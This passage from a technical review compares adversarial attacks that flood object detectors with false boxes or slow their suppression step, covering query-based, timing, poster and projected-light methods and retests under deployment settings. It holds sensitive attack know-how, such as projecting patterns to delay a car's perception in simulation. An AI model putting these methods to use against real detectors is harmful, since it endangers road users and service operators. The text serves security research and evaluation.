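| Labelled objects per image | About 7 | About 18, more than half of them cars |

COCO includes images of kitchens, sports fields and animals as well as streets. BDD100K contains only images from car cameras, but *Phantom Sponges* notes that they cover different weather, road scenes and times of day. A tester can therefore compare an attack's results on clear days and rainy nights. Lighting could affect a universal perturbation because pixel values can't go below 0. If the perturbation subtracts 7 from a pixel value of 3, the value drops by only 3, so a dark frame loses part of the perturbation.

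### How the images affect the count

The percentage of reported boxes that are false can mislead when comparing an attack's effect on COCO and BDD100K, because it depends on how many correct boxes the detector reports. Suppose a detector reports 6 correct and 2 false boxes on a COCO image, and 15 correct and 5 false boxes on a busier BDD100K image, so 25% are false on each. If an attack adds 100 false boxes to each image and changes nothing else, the percentage rises to 94% on the COCO image but only 88% on the BDD100K image. The detector looks more robust on BDD100K even though the attack added the same number of boxes. Reporting the number of false boxes added per image avoids this problem.

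An attack could raise the false-positive count on BDD100K just by shifting boxes slightly, because resizing makes small objects even smaller. At an input width of 640 pixels, a BDD100K frame shrinks to half its size, while most COCO photographs keep theirs. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide in the original frame becomes 10 pixels wide. If an attack moves the pedestrian's box 4 pixels sideways, its IoU with the ground truth falls to 6/14, or 0.43. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the correct box becomes a false positive. The same shift on a car 100 pixels wide after resizing leaves an IoU of 0.92.

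Tests by Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that small objects are easier to attack. They used EBAD, an attack that makes detectors misclassify objects. On a version of Faster R-CNN that the attacker had not used, average precision fell by 27% for small objects and 14% for large ones. Most other detectors showed the same pattern, but the main YOLOv3 model lost about as much average precision on small objects (21%) as on large ones (22%).

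Differences between the COCO and BDD100K class lists can produce false positives even on clean images. Eight of BDD100K's ten classes have a direct counterpart in COCO. The other two are "rider", which a COCO-trained detector will usually label "person", and "traffic sign", for which COCO has only "stop sign". Unless the tester merges "rider" with "person", a correctly located cyclist counts as a false positive. *Phantom Sponges* avoids this problem by comparing the detector's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one. This also works on unlabelled images, but it can't show which of the clean boxes were already false.

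Many false positives in one class lower mAP more when a dataset has fewer classes. Losing all the average precision of one class lowers mAP by up to 10 points on BDD100K, which has ten classes, but by at most 1.25 on COCO, which has 80. The COCO evaluation code scores at most 100 boxes per class in each image, so the limit is 1,000 boxes per image on BDD100K and 8,000 on COCO.

An image's shape can change the number of candidate boxes, because the Ultralytics code can pad the image either to a full square or only to the next multiple of 32 pixels. With YOLOv5, a BDD frame scaled to 640 pixels wide produces 25,200 candidates with square padding and 15,120 with minimal padding. A 640 by 480 photograph produces 25,200 or 18,900. In the Phantom Sponges tests on BDD, up to 19,200 candidates reached NMS, so those tests can't have used minimal padding. An operator who uses minimal padding on BDD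 frames gives the attacker 40% fewer boxes.

### Settings in the attack papers

The table compares the main tests of three attacks on NMS. A dash marks a setting to confirm in the paper or its code before repeating the test.

| Setting | Daedalus | Phantom Sponges | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | COCO | BDD, MTSD, PASCAL VOC | COCO |
| Test images | 10 per strength, plus 100 at two strengths | 500 per dataset | 1,000 |
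| Main detector | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5s and YOLOv5n |
| Input size in pixels | 416 × 416 | Probably 640 × 640 | 640 × 640 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.5, for objectness | 0.25 | — |
| NMS threshold | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Emission cap (`max_det`) | Above 2,800, judging by the output | — | No effect on the counts, which reach 24,381 |
| Perturbation budget | No fixed limit | L2 norm, mainly 30 and 70 | — |
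| Main measures | False-positive share, mAP | Candidates entering NMS, time, recall | Candidates, survivors, time, mAP |

Daedalus and Phantom Sponges differ in every row of the table, so their results can't show whether false positives are easier to induce on COCO or BDD. Groundswell and the modified version of Phantom Sponges also used BDD, but none of the five papers reports false-positive counts for both datasets.

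Winter and colleagues list the datasets used for twelve recent attacks. Only one, Adversarial Semantic Contours, used both COCO and BDD. It hides objects, and its main measure is a success rate. Another attack on the list uses patches to create false objects and reports how many it adds, but it uses aerial photographs.

### One attack, four results

Two groups have tried to compare attacks under common conditions. Nguyen and colleagues ran five attacks on all 5,000 COCO validation images, with ten steps per attack and, for most of them, a limit of 10/255 on the change to any pixel value. They excluded methods with outdated code or unclear set-up instructions, which ruled out Daedalus and Phantom Sponges. In their 2026 benchmark, Winter and colleagues tested Phantom Sponges, EBAD, OSFD and CAA (another misclassification attack) on seven detectors trained on COCO, but they used test images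 from PASCAL VOC.

Both groups also tried TOG's fabrication attack on YOLOv3, which allows a comparison with the results of Chow and colleagues:

| Test | Clean mAP | mAP after the attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, COCO | 54.2 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Winter and colleagues, TOG's own YOLOv3 | 78.7 | 37.1 | 53% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, COCO | 52.8 | 38.3 | 27% |
| Winter and colleagues, another YOLOv3 implementation | 75.8 | 68.2 | 10% |

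The third test allowed slightly larger pixel changes than the first and the same number of steps, but the attack did far less damage. Nguyen and colleagues had rewritten TOG for a different software library and warn that their results may differ from the originals. The last row shows that an attack can lose most of its effect on another implementation of the same detector, so the name "YOLOv3" doesn't identify a target precisely enough.

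Resizing may explain part of the gap. In tests by Winter and colleagues, AFOG, an attack on transformer-based detectors, lowered DETR's mAP to 13.2 at the image size the attack used. After they resized the altered images to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.6, compared with 80.3 on clean images. They left AFOG and TOG out of the main benchmark because they wanted attacks that keep working under changed conditions.

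Running an attack for too few steps can also make it look harmless. In the COCO test, Nguyen and colleagues ran DPatch for ten steps, although it normally takes at least 1,000. It lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 6.4%, about as much as random noise did (5.9%).

### Accuracy losses that may not come from phantom boxes

Winter and colleagues attribute the small effect of Phantom Sponges on YOLOv3 to its aim of preserving detections, but their settings don't support this. They gave the max-objects loss a weight of 1. In *Phantom Sponges*, the weights of that loss and the IoU loss, which preserves detections, add up to 1, so the IoU loss had a weight of 0.

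With the same L2 budget and no IoU loss, the original attack left YOLOv5s with 3.7% of its clean detections on PASCAL VOC images. In the benchmark, YOLOv3 lost only 11% of its classification success ratio. The different detector may explain this, or a lower confidence threshold may have let weakened detections count. The attack may also have barely worked in the benchmark. A count of false boxes would help determine which explanation is right.

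The results on other detectors also suggest that phantom boxes weren't the main cause. The table shows the relative drop in mAP, in per cent.

| Detector | Phantom Sponges, made on YOLOv3 | EBAD, tuned to YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 16.0 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.2 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR | 18.4 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
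| YOLOX | 19.1 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| DINO | 2.3 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 |

Phantom Sponges did at least as much harm to Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOX as to the detector it was designed for. DETR doesn't use NMS, so the harm to it can't come from boxes that NMS failed to remove. General damage to the image is a more likely cause. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same L2 norm would test this explanation.

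Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors. This holds for DINO, but DETR, an older transformer-based model, lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD. DINO lost 40% when they computed OSFD on a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer as its backbone (the part that extracts image features). This version worked better than the one computed on YOLOv3, possibly because DINO also has a Swin backbone, though a larger one.

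Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap on COCO. The EBAD attack, computed on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, lowered the mAP of GLIP and Grounding DINO, two detectors pretrained on images and text, by 4% to 9%. Random noise, used as a control, lowered it by 2% to 4%, about half as much, so the attack was less effective than it would have seemed without the comparison.

The benchmark's two extra measures do separate some kinds of damage. On YOLOv3, EBAD lowered the classification success ratio by 51% but APloc, which ignores class labels, by only 20%. OSFD lowered them by 70% and 94%, so it also disrupted the detector's ability to locate objects. (In the table of these results, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 have their own figures, but the rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical, probably because of a copying error.)

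### How much the attack damages the picture

Perturbation budgets in different papers aren't always comparable, even when they use the same symbol. Winter and colleagues point out that ε limits the total change to a pixel value in EBAD, but only the change per step in CAA. OSFD with ε set to 5 changed pixel values by up to 7.

They therefore also measured LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares its internal activations. OSFD had the smallest maximum pixel change in the benchmark but an LPIPS of 0.19, while EBAD, with changes of up to 10 steps, had only 0.11. Ranking the two attacks by maximum pixel change would therefore put them in the wrong order of visibility. The L2 norm agreed better with LPIPS. The researchers found changes hardly visible at LPIPS values below 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3, but they say that setting such limits would require a proper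 study.

CAA's stronger version had a mean LPIPS of 0.31, but the standard deviation was 0.13, so some of its images probably looked almost clean while others were plainly distorted.

### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues also fine-tuned detectors on attacked images to make them more robust. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 after training on different sets of images.

| Training images | Clean | EBAD, up to 50 steps of 255 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
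|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The mixture kept nearly all the protection against OSFD and added 11 points against EBAD, but scored 2.8 points lower on clean images than ordinary training. The researchers think the combination works because one attack mainly disrupts locations and the other mainly disrupts classes.

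The mixture helped much less against Phantom Sponges, the only attack of the four designed to add objects. Training on Phantom Sponges itself brought mAP almost back to the clean level. But Phantom Sponges adds the same pattern to every image, so the detector may have learned to ignore that pattern. A new pattern computed against the retrained detector would be a harder test. These mAP figures also don't show whether any of this training reduces the number of false positives under attack.

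### When a false box counts as a failed attack

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tested patches that hide pedestrians. They object to mAP for almost the opposite reason, that it can make an attack look too successful. Suppose a patch breaks one correct box on a pedestrian into three small ones, each with an IoU below 0.5. The detector's mAP falls because it has three false positives and a missed object. But a car would still brake, because the detector still places boxes where the pedestrian is.

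Their own measure, the practical attack success rate, counts an image as a success only if at least one person has no predicted box touching them. This makes sense for attacks that hide people, but it can't measure false-positive inflation. In a frame full of phantom boxes, each pedestrian will probably touch at least one box, so the attack would score close to zero even if the detector's output were useless.

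The researchers trained each patch on one detector and a set of low-resolution photographs, then tested it on other detectors and datasets. To prepare for driving scenes, they placed some training photographs on a larger blank canvas, which made people smaller relative to the image. The tests included 475 COCO images and 1,689 BDD images, all chosen because YOLOv3 had found a person in them.

The patch trained on SSD hid at least one person in 77% of the BDD images, averaged over seven other detectors, but in only 53% of the images from KITTI, another driving dataset. Results for this kind of attack on one driving dataset therefore don't necessarily hold on others. The paper's main results average COCO with the seven driving datasets, so they can't be used to compare COCO and BDD directly.

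In the tests across detectors, a control patch of random colours counted as a successful attack in 16% to 23% of the images, depending on the detector. Cao and colleagues place a patch on every person in the image and need to hide only one, so covering part of a small pedestrian may sometimes be enough.

### Settings that a comparable test must state

A fair comparison between COCO and BDD would use the same detector on both, with the eight shared classes and riders counted as people. To make its false-positive counts comparable with those of other tests, a paper should state:

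- **Images:** the dataset split, the number of images and how the testers chose them, and the number of labelled objects per image.
- **Detector:** the exact weights and software version, the training dataset, and any merging of classes.
- **Image processing:** the input size, the padding, and whether the testers saved or resized the altered image before detection.
- **Filtering:** the confidence and NMS thresholds, whether NMS compares boxes across classes, and the limits before and after it.
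- **Perturbation:** the norm, the budget, the pixel scale, the number of steps, and the result for random noise of the same size.
- **Matching:** the IoU needed for a correct box, and the treatment of crowd regions.
- **Counts:** correct boxes, phantoms, duplicates and other false boxes per image, before and after the attack, with the spread across images as well as the average.

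## What the attacker must know and control

Nearly all the attacks described so far assume an attacker who has the detector's weights and can change the image file. Few real attackers meet both requirements. Someone who uploads a photograph to a commercial image-recognition service controls every pixel but doesn't know the model, its thresholds or even the size the photograph will be scaled to. Someone who wants to confuse a passing car may know its detector exactly, if the manufacturer used a public model, but can change only what the camera sees.

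### Where each attack stands

The detector's weights are the most useful thing to know because they let the attacker compute gradients. An attacker who knows only the architecture has to train a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers. Thresholds are easier to guess because many operators keep the published defaults, but a wrong guess can still spoil an attack such as Phantom Sponges, whose phantom boxes may only just pass the threshold the attacker assumed.

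Muller, Song and colleagues found in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* that Phantom Sponges patterns computed from dark images worked only on dark surfaces, such as roads and shadows. An attacker computing a universal pattern therefore needs sample images that resemble what the target's camera will see, even if they aren't the detector's own training data.

Two groups have attacked detectors without access to the model weights. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only the boxes that a detector reports. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) also uses the detector's response time. DetStorm, an attack by Muller and colleagues, requires the weights but not control of the image file, because it projects light onto the scene.

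| Attack | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, Daedalus, *Overload* | Weights | Each image file, altered separately |
| Phantom Sponges, its modified version, Groundswell | Weights and similar images | Every frame, with one fixed pattern |
| Daedalus posters | Weights and a video of the scene | A printed sheet in view of the camera |
| DetStorm | Detector weights, but not the type of NMS or tracker | Light on surfaces in view |
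| False objects, Chen and colleagues | Reported boxes | Each image file, with up to 4,000 queries |
| Timing, Biton and colleagues | Reported labels and response time | Each image file, with many queries |

The table classifies Groundswell by how it was tested. Its designers suggest a sticker on the camera lens or a projection onto a surface ahead of the car, but they tested it only on image files, as Gu and colleagues point out.

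Gu and colleagues also describe two ways of tampering with the detector itself. An attacker can poison the training data so that NMS becomes slow whenever an image contains a chosen trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. An attacker can also flip bits of the model's parameters in memory. One group flipped 31 bits and slowed a detector by up to 71.6 milliseconds, a factor of 20.4.

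### What a white-box result establishes

Wang and colleagues' white-box attack raised the false-positive share to 99.9%, which showed that altered photographs can make YOLOv3 fail in this way. The weakness matters even if no outsider can exploit it today, because somebody may later leak the weights or extract them from a device they have bought. White-box attacks are also a good test of a defence, since one that depends on the attacker lacking information may fail once the attacker gets it.

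An attacker who has the detector's weights can compute the gradient, which shows in one calculation which way to change every pixel value to increase false positives. Without the weights, the attacker has to work this out from the detector's responses or from another model, and may not find an image that works.

Results from Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much harder the attack is without access to the detector's internals. They count an attack as successful if the detector reports more than 20 extra objects. White-box attacks, which have that access, succeeded every time, with fewer iterations and smaller changes to the image. Their own black-box attack succeeded on at most 83% of images against YOLOv8 and 18% against Google's commercial service, even though it could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a 255-point scale, four times the limit for the white-box attack TOG.

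White-box access is sometimes realistic. Anyone can download the standard YOLO weights, so if an operator uses them unchanged, the attacker can get an exact copy of the target model. But many operators train the model further on their own images, which changes the weights. The attacker also has to identify the right version and size of the model, and Muller and colleagues suggest using the product's technical specifications to do this.

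### Why a flood of boxes rarely transfers

An attack on one image classifier can transfer to another fairly easily, because it succeeds if the second classifier chooses any wrong label. Flooding a detector with false positives requires much more. YOLOv3 outputs 85 numbers for each of its 10,647 candidate boxes, or 904,995 per image. Daedalus has to raise the scores of thousands of these candidates and shrink many of their boxes, each tied to a particular grid cell and anchor. YOLOv8 has no anchors or objectness score, so many of the numbers that Daedalus manipulates in YOLOv3 have no counterpart there.

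Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the backbones, which extract such different features that a perturbation effective against one may have little effect on another.

Tests by Muller and colleagues support this explanation. They computed DetStorm patterns on one YOLO model and applied them to others, including YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and five sizes of YOLOv5. None of the patterns caused a flood on another model, even between sizes of YOLOv5, which have the same default grids and anchors, so a different output layout can't be the only obstacle. In the retest that Gu and colleagues describe, floods also didn't transfer across YOLO versions or sizes.

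The patterns did have other effects on the new models:

- 63% hid real objects.
- 16% created a few false objects, never more than five.
- 21% created only objects with a confidence below 0.1, which an ordinary threshold removes.

Hiding an object may transfer more easily because the pattern only has to disturb the few candidates that respond strongly to the object. But DetStorm's patterns are bright, and any bright pattern might hide some objects. Testing random patterns of the same brightness would show how much of the effect comes from the attack's design.

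### One perturbation for three detectors

Wang and colleagues tried to make their attack transfer to unknown detectors by attacking several popular ones at once. If most people use the same few models with the same downloaded weights, an attacker can compute one perturbation that works on all of them and will probably work on an unknown target too.

To find out which models were popular, they collected the names, descriptions and readme files of 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub. They searched the readme files for 45 model names and assigned each project to the model it mentioned most often.

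| Model | Projects |
|---|---|
| SSD | 605 |
| YOLOv3 | 251 |
| Faster R-CNN | 236 |
| R-CNN | 178 |
| YOLOv2 | 164 |
| RetinaNet | 75 |
| YOLOv1 | 52 |
| All seven | 1,561 (92%) |

Wang and colleagues then averaged the Daedalus loss over YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet to compute a single perturbation for each image. GPU memory limited them to three models. The altered images they show produced dense false boxes on all three detectors. The three detector names cover 931 of the 1,696 projects, and Wang and colleagues write that such an image "can already break 54.9%" of the total.

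But they didn't attack any of those projects. The 54.9% is the share of projects whose readme files mention one of the three models most often, and projects that name the same model may not use the same weights. The SSD in their ensemble uses the VGG-16 backbone, while other projects combine SSD with different backbones. Even two implementations of YOLOv3 can react very differently to the same attack, as Winter and colleagues found with TOG. The projects are also public code, so they may not be representative of the detectors that companies run, and the count predates YOLOv5.

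The test on the three detectors doesn't show transfer either, because the attack's loss included all three, which makes it a white-box attack on three models at once. Testing transfer would require computing the perturbation on two of them, say YOLOv3 and SSD, and then trying it on RetinaNet. Muller and colleagues say that this kind of training can't produce attacks that work on models the attacker leaves out.

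The ensemble could still help an attacker who knows that the target uses one of three specific sets of weights but not which one. Wang and colleagues say in their conclusion that it is difficult to make universal images that work with no knowledge of the target.

### Building false objects from a detector's responses

In 2023, *Overload* noted that nobody had yet studied latency attacks that work without access to the model. The same four researchers then studied them in *Steal Now and Attack Later*, whose title refers to "steal now, decrypt later", the practice of collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

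The main difficulty is that a detector reports only the boxes that pass its filters. If a change to the image raises a phantom box's confidence from 0.01 to 0.2, the reported boxes stay the same, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with image fragments that detectors already recognise as objects.

The attacker collects fragments of objects from public photographs, divides the target image into a grid, and pastes the fragments into cells where the detector reports few objects. These additions are obvious at first, so the attacker reduces the changes step by step to fit the perturbation budget, querying the detector to see which objects it still detects and going back a step if too many disappear. The final photograph contains faint traces of the added objects.

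The table shows how often the attack, using fragments from COCO, produced more than 20 extra objects. The columns give the largest permitted change to a pixel value, in steps of 255.

| Target | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 8% | 15% | 42% | 81% |
| FCOS, a single-pass detector without anchors | 5% | 12% | 29% | 49% |
| RetinaNet | 3% | 9% | 22% | 37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2% | 10% | 21% | 35% |
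| DETR | 1% | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| Google's vision service | 0% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| SSD300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft's Azure vision service | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fragments from another dataset, Open Images, gave similar results, with 83% on YOLOv8 and 18% on Google's service at the largest budget.

More than 20 extra objects is a substantial number of false positives. If a photograph has 7 correct boxes and all of them survive, 21 false ones make 75% of the boxes false. But white-box attacks leave thousands of false boxes, and a few dozen would hardly slow NMS. Chen and colleagues assume that processing time rises in proportion to the number of objects and don't measure the delay, so their results are evidence that the attack inflates false positives, but not that it increases latency.

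The commercial services in the table are also a better test of attacks made without the model's weights than the open models are, because an attacker who can run YOLOv8 locally has its weights and can use a stronger method. On Google's service, the attack failed completely at 16 steps and worked on fewer than one in five images at 32.

The attack failed completely on two targets, SSD and Azure. It tends to break large objects into small ones, which SSD detects poorly. Azure discards objects smaller than 5% of the image, so Chen and colleagues say the attack was bound to fail there. They also couldn't explain some of the behavior of Google's service. When it reported a "2D barcode", for example, other objects could vanish from the results even if they were far away in the image.

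An attacker can choose the fragments with little knowledge of the target. Collecting them with YOLOv8 instead of the target model lowered the success rate by at most 6 percentage points, and 500 photographs were enough. Knowing the image size seems more important. All the tests used 640 by 640 pixels, and Chen and colleagues warn that if a service shrinks its images a lot, the fine detail in the perturbation disappears.

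### Suppression time as a leak

An attacker who sees only the detector's labels can learn more from its response time, which depends partly on how long NMS takes. For example, a small change to the input might weaken the detection of a car, but the detector still reports the car. If fewer duplicate boxes now pass the confidence threshold, NMS has fewer boxes to process and the response comes slightly sooner.

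Biton and colleagues measured this effect on YOLOv3. For pictures of a single object, the rank correlation between the number of candidates entering NMS and its running time was 0.83, where 1 would mean that more boxes always took longer. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they repeated each picture in a 7 by 7 grid, which multiplied the effect of each extra box. Measuring over a network weakened the correlation only slightly. To isolate NMS time, they subtracted the time taken to process all-black images of different sizes, which give NMS almost no boxes to process.

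An attacker can use the detector's processing time to hide objects. In each round, the attacker sends 20 random variants of the image and moves towards those that the detector processes faster. On 280 COCO images, this required a smaller perturbation than the same search using only labels. An attacker who wanted to add boxes could in principle look for slower responses instead, but the experiments don't test that.

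The leak may also depend on unusually slow software. In a related test on images repeated in a 5-by-5 grid, Biton and colleagues found that NMS took at least 75 seconds for 6.8% of the pictures used in training, against 2.9% of others. They suggest that an attacker could use this difference to tell whether a set of pictures was in the training data. But in the Phantom Sponges tests, NMS took only about 2 milliseconds on a clean image. Differences on that scale would probably be much harder to measure, especially over a network.

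### What queries cost

Chen and colleagues allow up to 4,000 queries per image, which would cost $6 at the price they give for Google's service, $1.50 per 1,000 requests. They claim an average cost below $1 per attack, which would mean fewer than 667 queries on average, but their detailed cost calculations are for collecting the fragments.

Gu and colleagues recommend counting failed attempts as well. If every attempt used all 4,000 queries and 15% to 18% succeeded, each success would cost $33 to $40. At $1 per attempt, each success would cost about $6. Neither amount would deter a determined attacker.

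Time is a bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues say that a request to Google takes up to 10 seconds, so 4,000 sequential requests could take 11 hours for one image. That rules out changing live video this way. The service also slowed down when they sent requests too often, and it rejected some images. Thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account might also attract attention.

Chen and colleagues estimate that collecting fragments has a one-time cost of less than $3 for renting a GPU, and they recommend this over using the commercial service. At the prices they give, 500 requests to Google would cost only 75 cents but take longer.

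The timing attack needs 21 queries per round, one for the current image and 20 for its variants, so a hundred rounds would take 2,100 queries. Query attacks mainly threaten online services, because an outsider usually can't send test images to the detector in somebody else's car. An attacker who buys the same car could query its detector, but might be able to extract the weights instead.

### Posters in a room

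An attacker who controls only part of the scene has to cope with distance, angle and light. Wang and colleagues filmed an indoor scene, computed Daedalus perturbations for the video and printed them as posters in three sizes. They report the range in which each poster worked:

| Size in pixels | Distance | Horizontal angle | Vertical angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 400 | 0.12 to 1.2 metres | Up to 16.5° either way | Up to 11.5° |
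| 720 × 720 | 0.21 to 1.5 metres | Up to 18° | Up to 12° |
| 1,280 × 1,280 | 0.2 to 1.8 metres | Up to 19.5° | Up to 12° |

In a demonstration, the posters caused false detections while the detector was supposed to identify a laptop and a monitor going into storage. A fixed camera above a shelf or a checkout might well stay within these ranges, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour would cross the largest poster's whole working range in about a tenth of a second, or three to four frames at 30 frames per second. The ranges don't measure how many false boxes the posters produced.

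Muller and colleagues dismiss the posters as impractical. They are right about the short distances. They also say the posters can't be moved between images and take 22 to 39 minutes to compute, but those times match what Wang and colleagues give for altering single image files, and Wang and colleagues report that their posters worked across different scenes. Muller and colleagues further object that the posters caused a delay of at most 0.03 seconds, which matters little for an attack meant to produce false boxes.

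### Projected light on the road

DetStorm projects patterns onto walls, signs and vehicles, so the attacker doesn't need a poster. Muller and colleagues tested it in 34 real-world trials in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them by day. A person drove a car equipped for autonomous driving while its camera recorded the scene. The researchers later played the recordings through the perception software on five computers, with the car stationary. The table gives the combined time for detection, NMS and tracking, in seconds.

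| Computer | Normal average | Average under attack | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, the car's own GPU | 0.06 | 1.79 | 3 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The headline delay of 8.1 seconds comes from a small, slow computer that wasn't in the car. The comparison with normal times is rough because those times come from BDD100K images rather than the same streets without the projector. Still, the difference is large on every computer.

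The software may have contributed a lot to these delays. Across all the DetStorm experiments, NMS took 41% of the time on average and tracking took 42%. If the same share held on the RTX 2080 Ti, NMS took about 0.7 seconds. Xia and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for 19,000 candidates on an RTX 3090, and the newer GPU alone probably doesn't explain why that was more than 20 times faster.

Muller and colleagues measured the reported 506% increase in detected objects in software rather than in these trials, by adding the patterns to BDD100K video only on surfaces that a projector could reach. The figure may be slightly too high. Their formula gives zero when the number of objects doesn't change, but elsewhere they describe a value of 1 as no effect. If 1 means no change, the attack raised the number to about five times the original rather than six. DetStorm was only 4% ahead, on average, of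 Phantom Sponges restricted to the same surfaces.

Muller and colleagues also claim that their attacker doesn't need to know which version of NMS the target uses. They tried two alternatives, DIoU and Confluence, which also consider the distance between boxes. All of DetStorm's false boxes survived both, while 79% of Phantom Sponges' boxes survived DIoU and 68% survived Confluence. They attribute the difference to the larger gaps Phantom Sponges leaves between its boxes. That seems backwards, because both methods treat nearby boxes as duplicates, so larger gaps should help boxes survive. The measurements may be right, but the reason for them is unclear.

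An attacker using a projector has less control over the image than one who can edit the image file. Nobody can project onto the sky, and the attack needs to reach much of the camera's view. When DetStorm could alter only 82% of the image, it created a fifth as many objects as when it could alter the whole image. The projected patterns must also be bright enough to show up against other light. On average, their brightest parts were 81% brighter than the surroundings, so bystanders would probably notice them.

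Unlike the posters, the projected pattern worked less well at close range. In a test on a flat wall, it usually had no effect on a camera 1 metre away but worked fully at 3 metres. The researchers think that a camera so close picks up flaws in the projector's resolution and sometimes can't see the whole pattern. The road trials used distances of up to 8 metres.

Muller and colleagues tested for collisions only in a simulator, where they put a stopped vehicle in front of a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. When the delay was at least 0.27 seconds, the camera system always failed to respond to the vehicle. In clear weather the car's laser sensor detected it late, and the car braked dangerously hard. In rain the laser sensor missed it too, and the car crashed every time. On the two fastest GPUs in the road trials, the average delay was below 0.27 seconds, although the longest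 delays were about twice that.

Gu and colleagues describe another projector attack, SlowPerception, which uses a universal pattern to create phantom objects that slow both NMS and the tracker. According to their survey, its designers report an average delay of 2.5 seconds in the physical world and a 97% collision rate. The collisions were simulated with a particular driving system, so the 97% isn't an estimate of how often real cars would crash.

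## Retesting the attacks under deployment settings

The designers of these attacks also chose the detectors, software settings and computers for their tests. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) tested four of the attacks under conditions closer to those of deployed detectors. They tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, the modified version of Phantom Sponges by Schoof and colleagues, and Overload. They conclude in their abstract that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy".

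That verdict is about delay, but the retest's box counts support the opposite conclusion about false positives. On YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, all four attacks still flooded the output at the default limit of 300 boxes.

### What EVADE tests

EVADE, the researchers' evaluation framework, tests whether an attack still works when the deployment settings differ from those its designers used. The tests covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three datasets (COCO and two sets of driving images), three export formats, 8-bit quantisation and three defences. The researchers generated 114 sets of attacked images.

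They chose the four attacks because the code for each is public. This ruled out DetStorm, the projector attack, even though Monteuuis and Petit also co-wrote the DetStorm paper. They argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but Gu and colleagues point out that this is an inference, not a measurement.

Developers usually train a detector in one software library and then convert it to an export format that runs faster on the target chip. Conversion can merge or reorder calculations, which changes the results slightly. Quantisation changes them more because it stores numbers as 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values. If those values cover the range from 0 to 12.75, they are 0.05 apart, and rounding can erase a change of 0.02. An attack that depends on many small changes inside the network might therefore fail on a quantised model.

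Monteuuis and colleagues mainly measured the number of boxes left after NMS, which they preferred to time because counts are easier to reproduce on different hardware. They kept `max_det`, the limit on reported boxes, at its default of 300 except when testing it as a defence. The attacks' original evaluations set it to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications. A high limit would explain how Overload could leave 2,250 boxes on its median YOLOv5s image.

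### Which changes stop the attacks

Gu and colleagues summarise the transfer results in their survey:

| What differs from the attacker's setting | Result |
|---|---|
| YOLO version | No transfer |
| Size of the model | No transfer |
| Dataset, for the two universal attacks | No transfer, even between the two driving datasets |
| Export format | Transfer |
| 8-bit quantisation | Overload transfers |

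An attacker therefore has to know the exact model but not the format it runs in. Converting downloaded public weights for a particular chip gives an operator no protection.

Overload's success on quantised models may come from continuing to raise scores after a box has passed the confidence threshold. Phantom Sponges stops rewarding a box at that point, so a small rounding error could push many of its boxes back below the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because Daedalus also pushes scores well past the threshold, and the survey reports no similar success for it.

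The failure to transfer between models matches what Muller and colleagues found for DetStorm. The two results aren't fully independent, because the papers share two authors. But the DetStorm team had no obvious reason to understate its own attack, so its negative result is more credible.

These results don't show how well the attacks work on a public model that an operator has trained further on new images. Such a copy starts from the public weights and may stay close to them, so an attack computed on those weights might work better on it than on a different size of YOLO, whose weights are trained separately. The results also don't cover the attack by Chen and colleagues that builds false objects from a detector's responses.

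The dataset result seems to contradict *Phantom Sponges*, in which a pattern trained on BDD also slowed the processing of LISA driving videos. Both findings could be right, because the original test used the strongest setting, and a pattern may work on one set of driving images but not on another with different lighting or camera positions. There is still a considerable risk that the attack will fail if the attacker can't try the pattern on images from the target's camera.

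### Why the retest finds little delay

To reach their conclusion about hardware, Monteuuis and colleagues used artificial sets of boxes to measure how NMS running time grew with the number of boxes on each platform. They then calculated how many boxes it would take to exceed the time budgets of various applications, which ranged from 100 to 500 milliseconds, and compared that with the number a detector can produce. When NMS ran on a GPU, no detector could produce enough boxes.

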